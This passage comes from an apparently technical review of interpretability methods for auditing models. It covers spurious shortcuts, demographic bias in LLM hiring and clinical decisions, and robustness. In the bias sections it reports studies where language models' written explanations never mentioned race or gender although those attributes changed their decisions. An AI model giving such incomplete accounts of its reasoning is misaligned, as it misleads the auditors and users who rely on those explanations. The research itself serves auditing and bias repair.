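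This result is a good reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it doesn't provide a detector that auditors can use. The second classifier learned from 70 models with the same artefact it had to find. An auditor usually has one model, no faulty examples and no idea what the artefact might be. Both image sets were also toy problems, and results on medical images could be much worse.

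Bolaños and colleagues had more success with sound. They chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter, and trained one classifier on clips with the extra sound and another on clips without it. To explain a decision, they silenced different 100-millisecond segments, observed how the classifier's output changed and kept the most important tenth of the clip. Six audio-language models described what remained. A language model then condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts, choosing ones that recurred within the class but not in others. They kept a concept only if at least three of the six audio models had produced it.

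| Target sound | Planted sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Related concept reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Man speaking | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Woman speaking | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method named three of them clearly. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", though an auditor could have identified it by listening to the clips. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, and the method correctly reported nothing about clocks. It also raised no false alarms about the planted sounds in the classifiers trained without them, but it did report "beep" and "explosion" for the clean applause classifier. The beeps were probably music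 that the method had cut into fragments, and the explosions were probably applause that the audio models had misidentified. An auditor who didn't know which sounds were planted might have spent time investigating both.

Several differences in design could explain why this worked better than the explanations in the earlier image study, though the experiments don't show which mattered most. The clips contained the cue, whereas the image study also tested heat maps on images without it. A language model compared many clips at once, so nobody had to spot a pattern in individual explanations, and it could use any words instead of a fixed list of concepts. The planted sounds were everyday ones with familiar names. Success was also easier to achieve, because the right concept only had to appear somewhere in the method's list, while people in the image study had to decide whether to recommend a model.

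The audio method needs only the classifier's outputs, so an auditor may not need access to activations to find cues that people can hear and name.

### Cues that people cannot see

Some shortcuts are hard to name because people can't perceive them. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in pixels, and Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why image models pick them up in *Invisible Shortcuts*. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so detecting focal length slightly helps a model tell the two subjects apart.

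To test this explanation, the researchers created a shortcut whose strength they could adjust. They defined 22 JPEG compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training image with either its class's setting or a random one. The more often they used the class's setting, the more accurately a linear probe could read the JPEG setting from the trained model's activations.

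As the correlation grew stronger, the model became more accurate at recognising objects in test images that the researchers had compressed in the same way as the training images, but less accurate on the original images. A developer who held back part of the altered collection for testing would have concluded that the model was improving.

A successful probe doesn't prove that a model relies on compression, so Stojnić and colleagues also measured how much compression interferes with classification. They classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a reference set. In one condition, only images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. A model that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both. The difference in accuracy grew with the strength of the planted correlation.

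The choice of which layer to probe also matters. After the second of the model's five blocks, probes could predict the JPEG setting accurately whether or not the researchers had planted a correlation. In later blocks, probe accuracy fell for the model trained on ordinary ImageNet, which suggests that the model was discarding the information, but kept rising for the model trained with a strong correlation. An auditor who probed only an early layer would have found little difference between the two models.

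SemanticLens would probably miss a shortcut like this, because a neuron's top images would have nothing in common that CLIP could match to a description. Probes detected it, but only because the researchers thought to label images by their compression settings. Training with a JPEG shortcut also made a model's activations more informative about resizing, camera make and aperture, so finding one kind of trace with a probe may be a sign that the activations encode others.

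### Patterns in the data that a classifier ignores

A suspicious correlation in the training data is a shortcut only if the classifier has learned it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether text classifiers had learned such correlations. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training set for this task, pairs containing the word "never" are unusually likely to be contradictions, but that alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word.

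In UNMASK, a language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. UNMASK then uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a third checks the edits. A pattern counts as a shortcut if these edits significantly reduce the classifier's probability for the associated label.

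The language model BERT used nine of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and the similar model RoBERTa used six. Both were trained on the same data, so no analysis of the data could have revealed this difference. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when the pattern was present.

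As the researchers expected, the method found no shortcuts in a classifier of positive and negative reviews. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. They explain that words such as "awful" are legitimate evidence of sentiment. That is why the words are not shortcuts, but it doesn't explain why removing them made no difference. The reason is probably that each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other words still conveyed it. The classifier could therefore still rely heavily on sentiment words in general.

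People checked 100 of the edits that the method accepted for the sentence-pair task and found that 94 preserved the correct label. However, the method often removes several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. It also finds only patterns that a simple rule can express, so it misses cues such as a writer's style. Like the audio method, it finds and tests shortcuts without reading activations. Internal measurements are more useful when nobody can describe the cue or edit it out of the input.

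### Removing a shortcut

Once a neuron for a shortcut has been found, an obvious repair is to delete it. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on the melanoma classifier by removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer. As a separate repair, they discarded images with artefacts, pasted artificial artefacts onto random training images, and retrained the classifier. Both repairs increased accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

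Deleting the neurons barely reduced the classifier's sensitivity to rulers, plasters and red tints, although that small improvement could have suggested otherwise. The researchers tested this by adding these features to clean test images. A red tint still cut the classifier's accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining made it much less sensitive.

The effect of the tint is puzzling. The audit had found that red skin counted as evidence against melanoma, so reddening a harmless lesion should have made the right answer more likely. The artificial tint may not resemble naturally red skin, or neurons the audit hadn't labelled as spurious may also respond to colour. Either way, the 40 neurons didn't account for all of the classifier's response to these cues.

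Correcting a single prediction is much easier than repairing a classifier. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a version of SemanticLens that let them strengthen or suppress SAE features. In one task, misleading words written on an image had caused the error, and in the other, the predicted occupation changed with the person's gender. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks. One needed four attempts to fix the error caused by the written words, and never recognised the problem. The tool displayed the right answer, so participants could keep adjusting features until the prediction matched it. Labarta and colleagues caution that both causes were easy to see and that success might not carry over to subtler ones. Several participants pointed out that a correction for one image might not generalise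 to others.

Removing information from activations can also damage a model. One repair Ravuru and Srivastava tried was LEACE, which erases chosen directions from the activations. On BERT, erasing the directions for the verified shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original task by about 15 percentage points. Their best repair for BERT instead changed the training, by rebalancing the examples and pairing the classifier with a small model that received only the shortcuts. This raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on a test in which words shared between the sentences are misleading, and lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 1.2 points.

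Stojnić and colleagues avoided such damage with a gentler edit. They added one linear layer to a finished image model and trained it to hide the JPEG setting from a probe while keeping the activations close to their original values. This reduced the models' sensitivity to JPEG compression and other traces without making them worse at recognising objects overall. However, models that are sensitive to these traces are better at detecting AI-generated images, so someone using the model for that might not want the edit.

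*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, introduces SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), a method in which a person chooses what to remove. In the main example, a classifier uses a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training biographies are men and all the nurses are women. As with the neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male", these data don't distinguish profession from gender. SHIFT finds the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. A person looks at what activates each feature and marks those that concern gender and not the job, and SHIFT ablates them. An optional last step retrains the classifier without those features. The test uses biographies in which gender and profession are independent.

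Later experiments support the ablation step. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that ablation did more than any other step to reduce the classifier's dependence on gender. Using SAEs that specialise in rare concepts raised accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with the paper's own method of selecting features, CircuitLasso, on three language models. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT on professions, or slightly more accurate, and its accuracy on gender stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

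SHIFT may have succeeded where deleting neurons from the melanoma classifier failed because SAE features separated the unwanted concept more cleanly, or because the task was simpler. In some later tests, no person read through the features to choose which ones to remove. *Decoding Dark Matter* chose features by measuring their effect on gender predictions in the balanced biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version, now a benchmark for SAEs, that chooses features with a probe trained to predict gender. Both procedures require someone to know that gender is the shortcut and to have labels for it. These tests are good evidence that ablation can remove a known shortcut, but they don't show whether a person reading through the features would notice an unknown one.

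## Analysing demographic bias

The biography classifier in the SHIFT experiment used gender as a shortcut for predicting a person's profession. Auditors have reason to look for such shortcuts even when they don't reduce accuracy, because a system that relies on gender or race may treat people unfairly. The standard evidence of unequal treatment is a *fairness gap*, a difference between groups in some average of the system's outputs. Internal measurements can't replace the fairness gap, but they might help to explain or remove it.

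### Fairness gaps

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified. A model invites 30 women to interview, 28 of them qualified, and 40 men, 35 of them qualified. These decisions produce three different gaps.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: share of applicants invited | 30% | 40% | 10 points lower for women |
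| Equality of opportunity: share of qualified applicants invited (recall) | 70% | 70% | none |
| Predictive parity: share of invited applicants who are qualified (precision) | 93.3% | 87.5% | 5.8 points higher for women |

Auditors should use equality of opportunity to check whether the model turns away qualified women, and demographic parity to check whether women get fewer interviews overall. This model has no gap in equality of opportunity but a large one in demographic parity.

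Many audits report only the absolute size of the gap between groups. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) also keep the sign, which shows which group the model favours. With more than two groups, they take the largest difference between any pair. The sign can differ between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent language models thousands of paired job applications and compared callback rates by race. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. A 2024 OpenAI model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 one had no detectable gap.

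Paired applications also rule out real differences in qualifications, which can contribute to raw gaps between groups. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, any consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name.

An auditor can measure all these gaps from the model's outputs, without access to its internals. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to hidden layers improves the estimates. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding or penalising the demographic parity gap during training so that some classifiers were much less fair than others. An auditing network then estimated each classifier's gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. Access to hidden layers reduced the average error by the 0.01 to 0.03 reported earlier, while using a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries,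 a large auditing network was accurate even when given only the classifier's predictions.

The main obstacle is sampling error. If an auditor collects 50 yes-or-no answers per group and about half are "yes", the difference between the two groups' "yes" rates has a standard error of 0.10. Reducing that to 0.02 takes 1,250 answers per group. The classifiers in the study had only five inputs, so the study's exact figures may not apply to a language model that processes CVs, but sampling error will affect any audit of this kind.

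Access to internals is therefore more useful for other purposes, such as finding out what causes a gap or trying to remove it. This involves three separate claims:

- **Readability:** an analyst can predict group membership from the activations.
- **Use:** group membership changes the model's decisions.
- **Repair:** removing group membership from the activations reduces harm.

### Reading group membership from activations

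Auditors often test whether a demographic attribute can be read from a model's activations by training a probe on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports that every such probe had an AUC of 1.000 for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same in both tests, so neither score can measure how biased a model is.

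Hai and Li explain the drop with a formula they call the purity law. The AUC is the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each group. α is the share of texts that contain a marker, such as "she". When α is 0.3, both texts have a marker in 9% of pairs, and a good probe ranks nearly all of these correctly. In another 42%, only one text has a marker. A good probe ranks these correctly too, because it gives the unmarked text a score in the middle. In the remaining 49%, neither text has a marker and the probe does no better than chance. The best possible AUC is therefore about 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

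The full formula allows for some overlap between the groups:

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here, s is the distance between the groups' average activations, relative to the spread within each group, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Any s above about 4 gives an AUC of almost 1 on matched sentences. GPT-2 XL had an s of about 40 for age and Qwen2.5-7B about 8 for gender, but both had an AUC of 1.000, so this test can't rank models by how strongly they represent a group.

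The trained probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 below the predicted maximum, which Hai and Li attribute to having only 300 examples. Under the theory's assumptions, no classifier can beat the maximum. More flexible probes usually did worse than linear ones at this sample size.

A probe can also fail because the test is too small. If the activations contain no information about the group, the AUC measured on n test items, half from each group, will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To call a result significant, the auditor requires the measured AUC to be z₁ standard deviations above 0.5. To have a good chance of passing this cut-off, the true AUC must be another z₂ standard deviations above it. The test therefore needs

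n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(AUC − ½)²)

z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. If the true AUC is 0.6, n must be at least 2.487² / (3 × 0.1²), or 207 items.

With only 50 items, the cut-off would be about 0.63, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.6 would pass it only about a third of the time. A negative result would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Hai and Li recommend reporting such an audit as "underpowered" rather than calling the model unbiased.

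The table applies the rule to three true AUCs and uses the purity law to show how common markers would have to be for a perfect probe to reach each AUC.

| True AUC | Share of texts with a marker | Items needed in a separate test set | Items needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 825 | 1,616 |
| 0.60 | 11% | 207 | 404 |
| 0.70 | 23% | 52 | 101 |

Cross-validation trains several probes, each on a different subset of the data, and scores every item with a probe that didn't train on it. These probes share much of their training data, which makes the combined AUC vary more than the simple formula predicts. Hai and Li measured this on random noise and recommend multiplying the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, which almost doubles the number of items needed. They also found that treating five reshuffles of the same data as five independent tests raised the false-alarm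 rate from 5% to between 22% and 37%.

Even these budgets may be too small, because they assume the best possible probe. In tests on artificial data, trained probes detected the signal half the time only when markers were 2 to 2.5 times as common as the theory predicts. The choice of layer also matters. The last layer was never the best one when markers were rare, and in five of eight cases the best was one of the first two.

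In the theory, curvature can also make a linear probe fail. The probe depends on straight-line distance, but activations may lie on a curved surface. Two cities on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 km apart along the surface but only about 12,700 km apart in a straight line through the planet. Similarly, two groups can be far apart along the activation surface but closer together for the probe. Curvature is hard to measure in real models, so Hai and Li treat it as a possible explanation for a weak score, not as a correction to apply.

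A high score can reflect ordinary understanding of a sentence rather than bias. A model that reads "She is a doctor" should represent that the doctor is a woman, and it would write worse English if it didn't. Hai and Li also tested for something closer to a stereotype. They applied the gender probes they had trained on sentences that indicated gender to sentences about professions that didn't mention it. The probes separated stereotypically male professions from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. These models therefore represent some professions as more male or female, but the test doesn't show whether that affects any decision.

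### Internal bias scores and decisions

Researchers met this problem before large language models, in word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. The most common bias score for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word, it takes the average cosine similarity to a list of male words and subtracts the average similarity to a list of female words. It then compares the results for two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about family. If "salary" scores 0.2 and "wedding" scores −0.2, the embedding associates "salary" more with the male words and "wedding" more with the female words.

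In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether lowering an embedding's WEAT score makes systems built on it fairer, as many researchers had assumed. They made embeddings more or less biased by dropping up to 5% of the training data or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. On top of each embedding, they trained a system to detect hate speech or to work out which person a pronoun refers to. They then compared the WEAT scores with the systems' gaps in precision and recall.

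"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) tested whether WEAT, a measure of bias in word embeddings, predicts bias in the systems that use those embeddings. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, it found no correlation that held in every setting. The clearest relationship was in the pronoun task, where one type of embedding showed a moderate positive correlation and another showed none. In English hate speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall between groups was positive when the experiments changed the embeddings and negative when they changed the training data. A developer who used WEAT to track progress could therefore make a system less fair while the score improved.

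Later work suggests that a mismatch between the two measurements was part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tests of the finished systems. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. The pronoun system could still have a substantial gap even when its embedding had a WEAT score of zero.

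Measuring an internal score and gaps in outputs on the same data can make the score look more useful than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal metric that had correlated strongly with gaps in outputs, and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation in those gaps when computed on a different dataset. Auditors who hope to use an internal score to predict bias in new settings should therefore test it on data that wasn't used to develop it.

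In language models, some internal bias scores track bias in use, but an auditor can't assume that a particular score will. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier studies that found weak links between internal bias and outcomes after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger links when users adapt a model through prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics to measure a model's original biases and its biases on prompted tasks, and found that biases can carry over. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that a metric computed from a model's internal representations tracks debiasing better than WEAT does.

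*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) similarly found that models' associations did not reliably predict their decisions, though it measured associations through prompts instead of activations. Eight current language models guessed the social status of people with various Chilean surnames by dividing 100 points among possible universities and schools. The same models then scored applicants who were identical except for their surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

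Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, the largest difference of any model, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had a difference of only 7 points, but was the only model whose decisions significantly favoured elite surnames, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was 0.2. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't rule out a strong relationship in general. The Gemini result does show that a model can strongly associate surnames with status while the surname has almost no effect on the decisions tested.

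### Race in clinical decisions

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined readability, use and repair in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients through each model, recorded the maximum value of each of about 16,000 SAE features across each summary, and trained a linear probe to predict the patient's race from these values.

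Ahsan and Wallace had to correct some feature labels before interpreting the features. The SAEs came with descriptions based on general text, and several were wrong for medicine. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and a "highway development" feature was active on words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had a language model relabel the features from clinical passages, which changed the highway label to one about dialysis and blood flow. An auditor who relied on the original labels would have dismissed both features as irrelevant to patients.

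In both models, the feature that best predicted race was one for mentions of African-American ethnicity. It alone separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. If mentions were equally common for both groups, the purity law would limit a perfect detector of these mentions to an AUROC of about 0.54, so the feature probably responds to other things too. That limit would be higher if doctors mention race mainly for Black patients.

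The passages that most strongly activated the feature support this interpretation. Some were about conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others were about cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in another model, gpt-oss-20b.

To test whether the feature affects decisions, they gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Each model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain its answer. Strengthening the feature made the smaller model describe every patient as Black, and the larger one 78% of them. The share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −0.01 in the smaller model and 0.09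 in the larger one.

These effects are very large, but they don't show that a patient's race causes them. The steered feature also responds to violence, prison and drugs, so strengthening it may suggest a dangerous patient directly. The neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" has the same ambiguity. A simpler test would be to write "African-American" or "white" into the same account and compare the answers. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other tasks and found much smaller differences.

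The steering experiment also lacked an important control. After strengthening the feature, Ahsan and Wallace replaced the model's activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction and compared the result with the untouched model, so the reconstruction error could account for some of the change. They report no run that used the SAE's reconstruction without steering, and none that strengthened a random feature. The error-preserving edit described earlier would have avoided the reconstruction error.

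The features for white patients partly substitute for these controls, because steering with them also involved a reconstruction but changed the answers very little. But Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a suitable feature for white patients in the middle layers, so they used later layers, where reconstruction may do less damage. In the larger model, the steering strength was also 15 times as high. The comparison makes it less likely that reconstruction alone caused the effect, but it can't show how much reconstruction contributed.

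None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model first wrote that race was "not mentioned" and answered no. After steering, it described the patient as African American, answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and medication. An auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong. The models explained their answers after giving them, so the result shows that explanations of this kind can be incomplete, but it is weaker evidence about models that reason before they answer.

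### Ablating race features

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by ablating race features, much as SHIFT ablates gender features. For each condition, they first asked the models 500 times to invent a patient who had it, and counted how many of the patients were Black.

| Condition | Model | Before | With an anti-bias prompt | With the race feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
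| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation beat prompting for all three conditions, but these runs also used reconstructed activations without a reconstruction-only comparison. The task was easy for the method, since ablating a feature that makes a model write "Black" should make it write "Black" less often. The ablation reduces a stereotype in invented cases but doesn't make decisions about real patients fairer.

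The more realistic tasks used real patient notes and a published set of cases about pain treatment. The researchers wrote each patient's race into the text, subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes", and compared the results for the Black and white versions. All five comparisons showed a significant difference. The largest was for uterine fibroids, where describing the patient as Black rather than white raised the "yes" logit relative to the "no" logit by 0.51, multiplying the odds of a "yes" by about 1.7. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

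This time, ablating seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one barely helped. The difference fell by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and didn't change in the other three comparisons. Ablating race features in five layers worked no better than ablating them in one. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five comparisons, but overcorrected in the fifth, cocaine abuse.

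Ahsan and Wallace also report that ablation changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. This figure doesn't measure the share of the bias that ablation removed. If a model prefers "yes" by 10 for white patients and by 10.2 for Black patients, removing the whole racial difference would change its preference for Black patients by only 2%. The differences between the Black and white versions are better evidence that the repair failed.

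Ahsan and Wallace point out that some conditions are more common in one group, so reducing every gap to zero would be the wrong goal in medicine. A model that had to diagnose every group at the same rate might ignore relevant symptoms. Ahsan and Wallace's tasks avoid this problem because the model has to judge what the notes say about one patient, so changing only the stated race should not change its answer.

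### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had much more success with hiring. They gave language models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In simple tests, the instruction worked, and the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

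Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, made the prompts stop working. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having these three models reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

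As in the clinical study, the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the explanations in the clinical study, because here the model wrote its reasoning before deciding.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used directions instead of SAE features. They took artificial texts about people from different groups, computed each group's average activation at every layer, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the difference so that a few highly variable numbers didn't dominate it, they had a direction u of length 1 for race and another for gender. They then changed each activation v to

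v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Suppose white candidates average 2 along the race direction and Black candidates average 6, so b is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down to 4, and one at 1 moves up to 4. Afterwards, every activation has the same value along that direction. The researchers applied this edit for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

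Moving activations to the midpoint changes them less than removing the direction completely, which would set them to 0 in this example, well outside the usual range for either group. In early tests, complete removal worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the midpoint edit, the gap was usually below 1 point and never above 2.5. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma 2, but by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

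The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names. Karvonen and Marks listed each candidate as a member of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap, although the researchers had found the race direction using texts that didn't involve colleges. This is good evidence that the direction represents race in general, not just a list of names. It also suggests a practical use for internal edits, because deleting names from a CV doesn't hide race if the college reveals it.

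### Why the two repairs had different results

One likely explanation is that the studies chose what to remove in different ways. An average difference between groups captures any information that consistently distinguishes them, even if an SAE would divide it among hundreds of features. Ahsan and Wallace removed only the few features whose labels mentioned race or ethnicity, so a model could still infer race from the others, including features for medical conditions. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may spread information about race more widely in realistic tasks than in simple ones, in which case removing a few features would leave more of it in place.

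The tasks also differed. A name or college on a CV is easy to separate from the candidate's skills, but race in a medical note may be closely tied to conditions that a doctor needs to consider. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that this is why ablation worked on invented patients but not on real notes. If they are right, the hiring method might also do worse on medical notes, or remove useful clinical information along with race.

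The number of layers edited probably mattered less. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and Ahsan and Wallace usually edited one, but editing five didn't improve the clinical results. The studies also measured success differently. An interview rate changes only when a decision switches between yes and no, whereas a logit difference also reflects small shifts that might not change any decision. Hiring models with gaps of 11 points therefore left more room for a visible improvement. Applying both edits to the same model and tasks would settle most of these questions.

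### Checking what a repair changed

A repair can change a model's decisions without removing the information behind them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several edits meant to switch the gender in Llama 2 7B's activations, so that the model would write "he" instead of "she", or the reverse. Before any edit, a probe recovered the original gender 78% of the time. Three standard edits made the model favour words for the new gender in 81% to 93% of cases, but newly trained probes then recovered the original gender 89% to 99% of the time.

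The edits had made the original gender easier for a probe to detect, probably because they moved activations in a direction that depended on that gender. The study's own method changed the model's preference in 99% of cases and reduced the probe's accuracy on gender to 63%. It also lowered probe accuracy on the person's profession from 56% to 50%.

Information about race or gender that remains after an edit isn't necessarily a fault. Karvonen and Marks wanted to make hiring decisions fairer, not to remove the concepts of race and gender from the model. But a developer who claims that an edit has erased gender should train a new probe after the edit, because the old probe would test only the direction that the edit was designed to change.

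Some edits also appear to reduce bias because they make a model answer less often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines this with BBQ, a test that asks questions about people from different groups and includes "cannot be determined" as an option. That option is correct only when the text doesn't contain the answer. An edit that made the model choose it every time would eliminate stereotyped answers, but the model would also be wrong whenever the text did contain the answer. The study therefore tests edits on both kinds of question and records how often the model gives a definite answer. It also compares each edit with edits of the same size in random directions, since disrupting a model in any direction might lower its bias score.

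Prompts can cause a similar problem. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to ignore race and gender, and compared their answers with those they gave when the text omitted this information. The instructions reduced the differences between groups but didn't eliminate them, and made the models more likely to say yes overall. In general, the instructions moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information. An auditor who measured only the gap between groups would have counted this as an improvement. Comparing a repaired model's answers with answers given without race or gender information would reveal the shift, provided that nothing else in the text indicates the group.

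## Analysing robustness to new and altered inputs

The hiring edit in the last section passed a small robustness test when it still worked on CVs that signalled race through a college instead of a name. Robustness analysis is meant to find out more generally whether a system will keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish two kinds of change. Natural changes include noise, blur, poor lighting, a failing sensor and *distribution shift*, in which the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers had. Adversarial changes are deliberate attempts to make the system fail. In the usual attack on an image classifier, the attacker searches for a change δ, with size below a limit ε, that makes the classifier misclassify the image when added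 to it.

An attacker looks for the worst case, so a classifier could withstand almost every pattern of random noise and still fail on the one an attacker finds. It could also withstand tiny changes to pixels but fail on images taken in fog. Robustness claims therefore have to be specific, for example that a classifier stays above a stated accuracy under a stated level of noise.

An auditor can test that claim from outputs alone, by adding the noise and counting the errors. The auditor can also see the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, without looking inside the network. Internal measurements are worth the extra work only if they add information beyond these. Researchers have used them to flag unfamiliar inputs, to judge whether a set of tests is thorough, and to predict or repair failures.

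### Distance from familiar activations

A stress test covers only the changes that someone thought of. To flag other unfamiliar inputs, an analyst can record a layer's activations on a reference set, usually the training data, and measure how far a new input's activations lie from them. Straight-line distance is a poor choice because some activations vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

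D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new activation vector and μ is the average over the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number in the vector and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 4 and 1, so Σ is diag(4, 1). An activation that differs from the average by (4, 1) scores 4²/4 + 1²/1 = 5, while one that differs by (1, 4) scores 1²/4 + 4²/1 = 16.25. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second activation scores higher because the second neuron rarely differs from its average by 4. If familiar activations followed a normal distribution, about 8% of them would score 5 or more, and only about 0.03% would score 16.25 or more.

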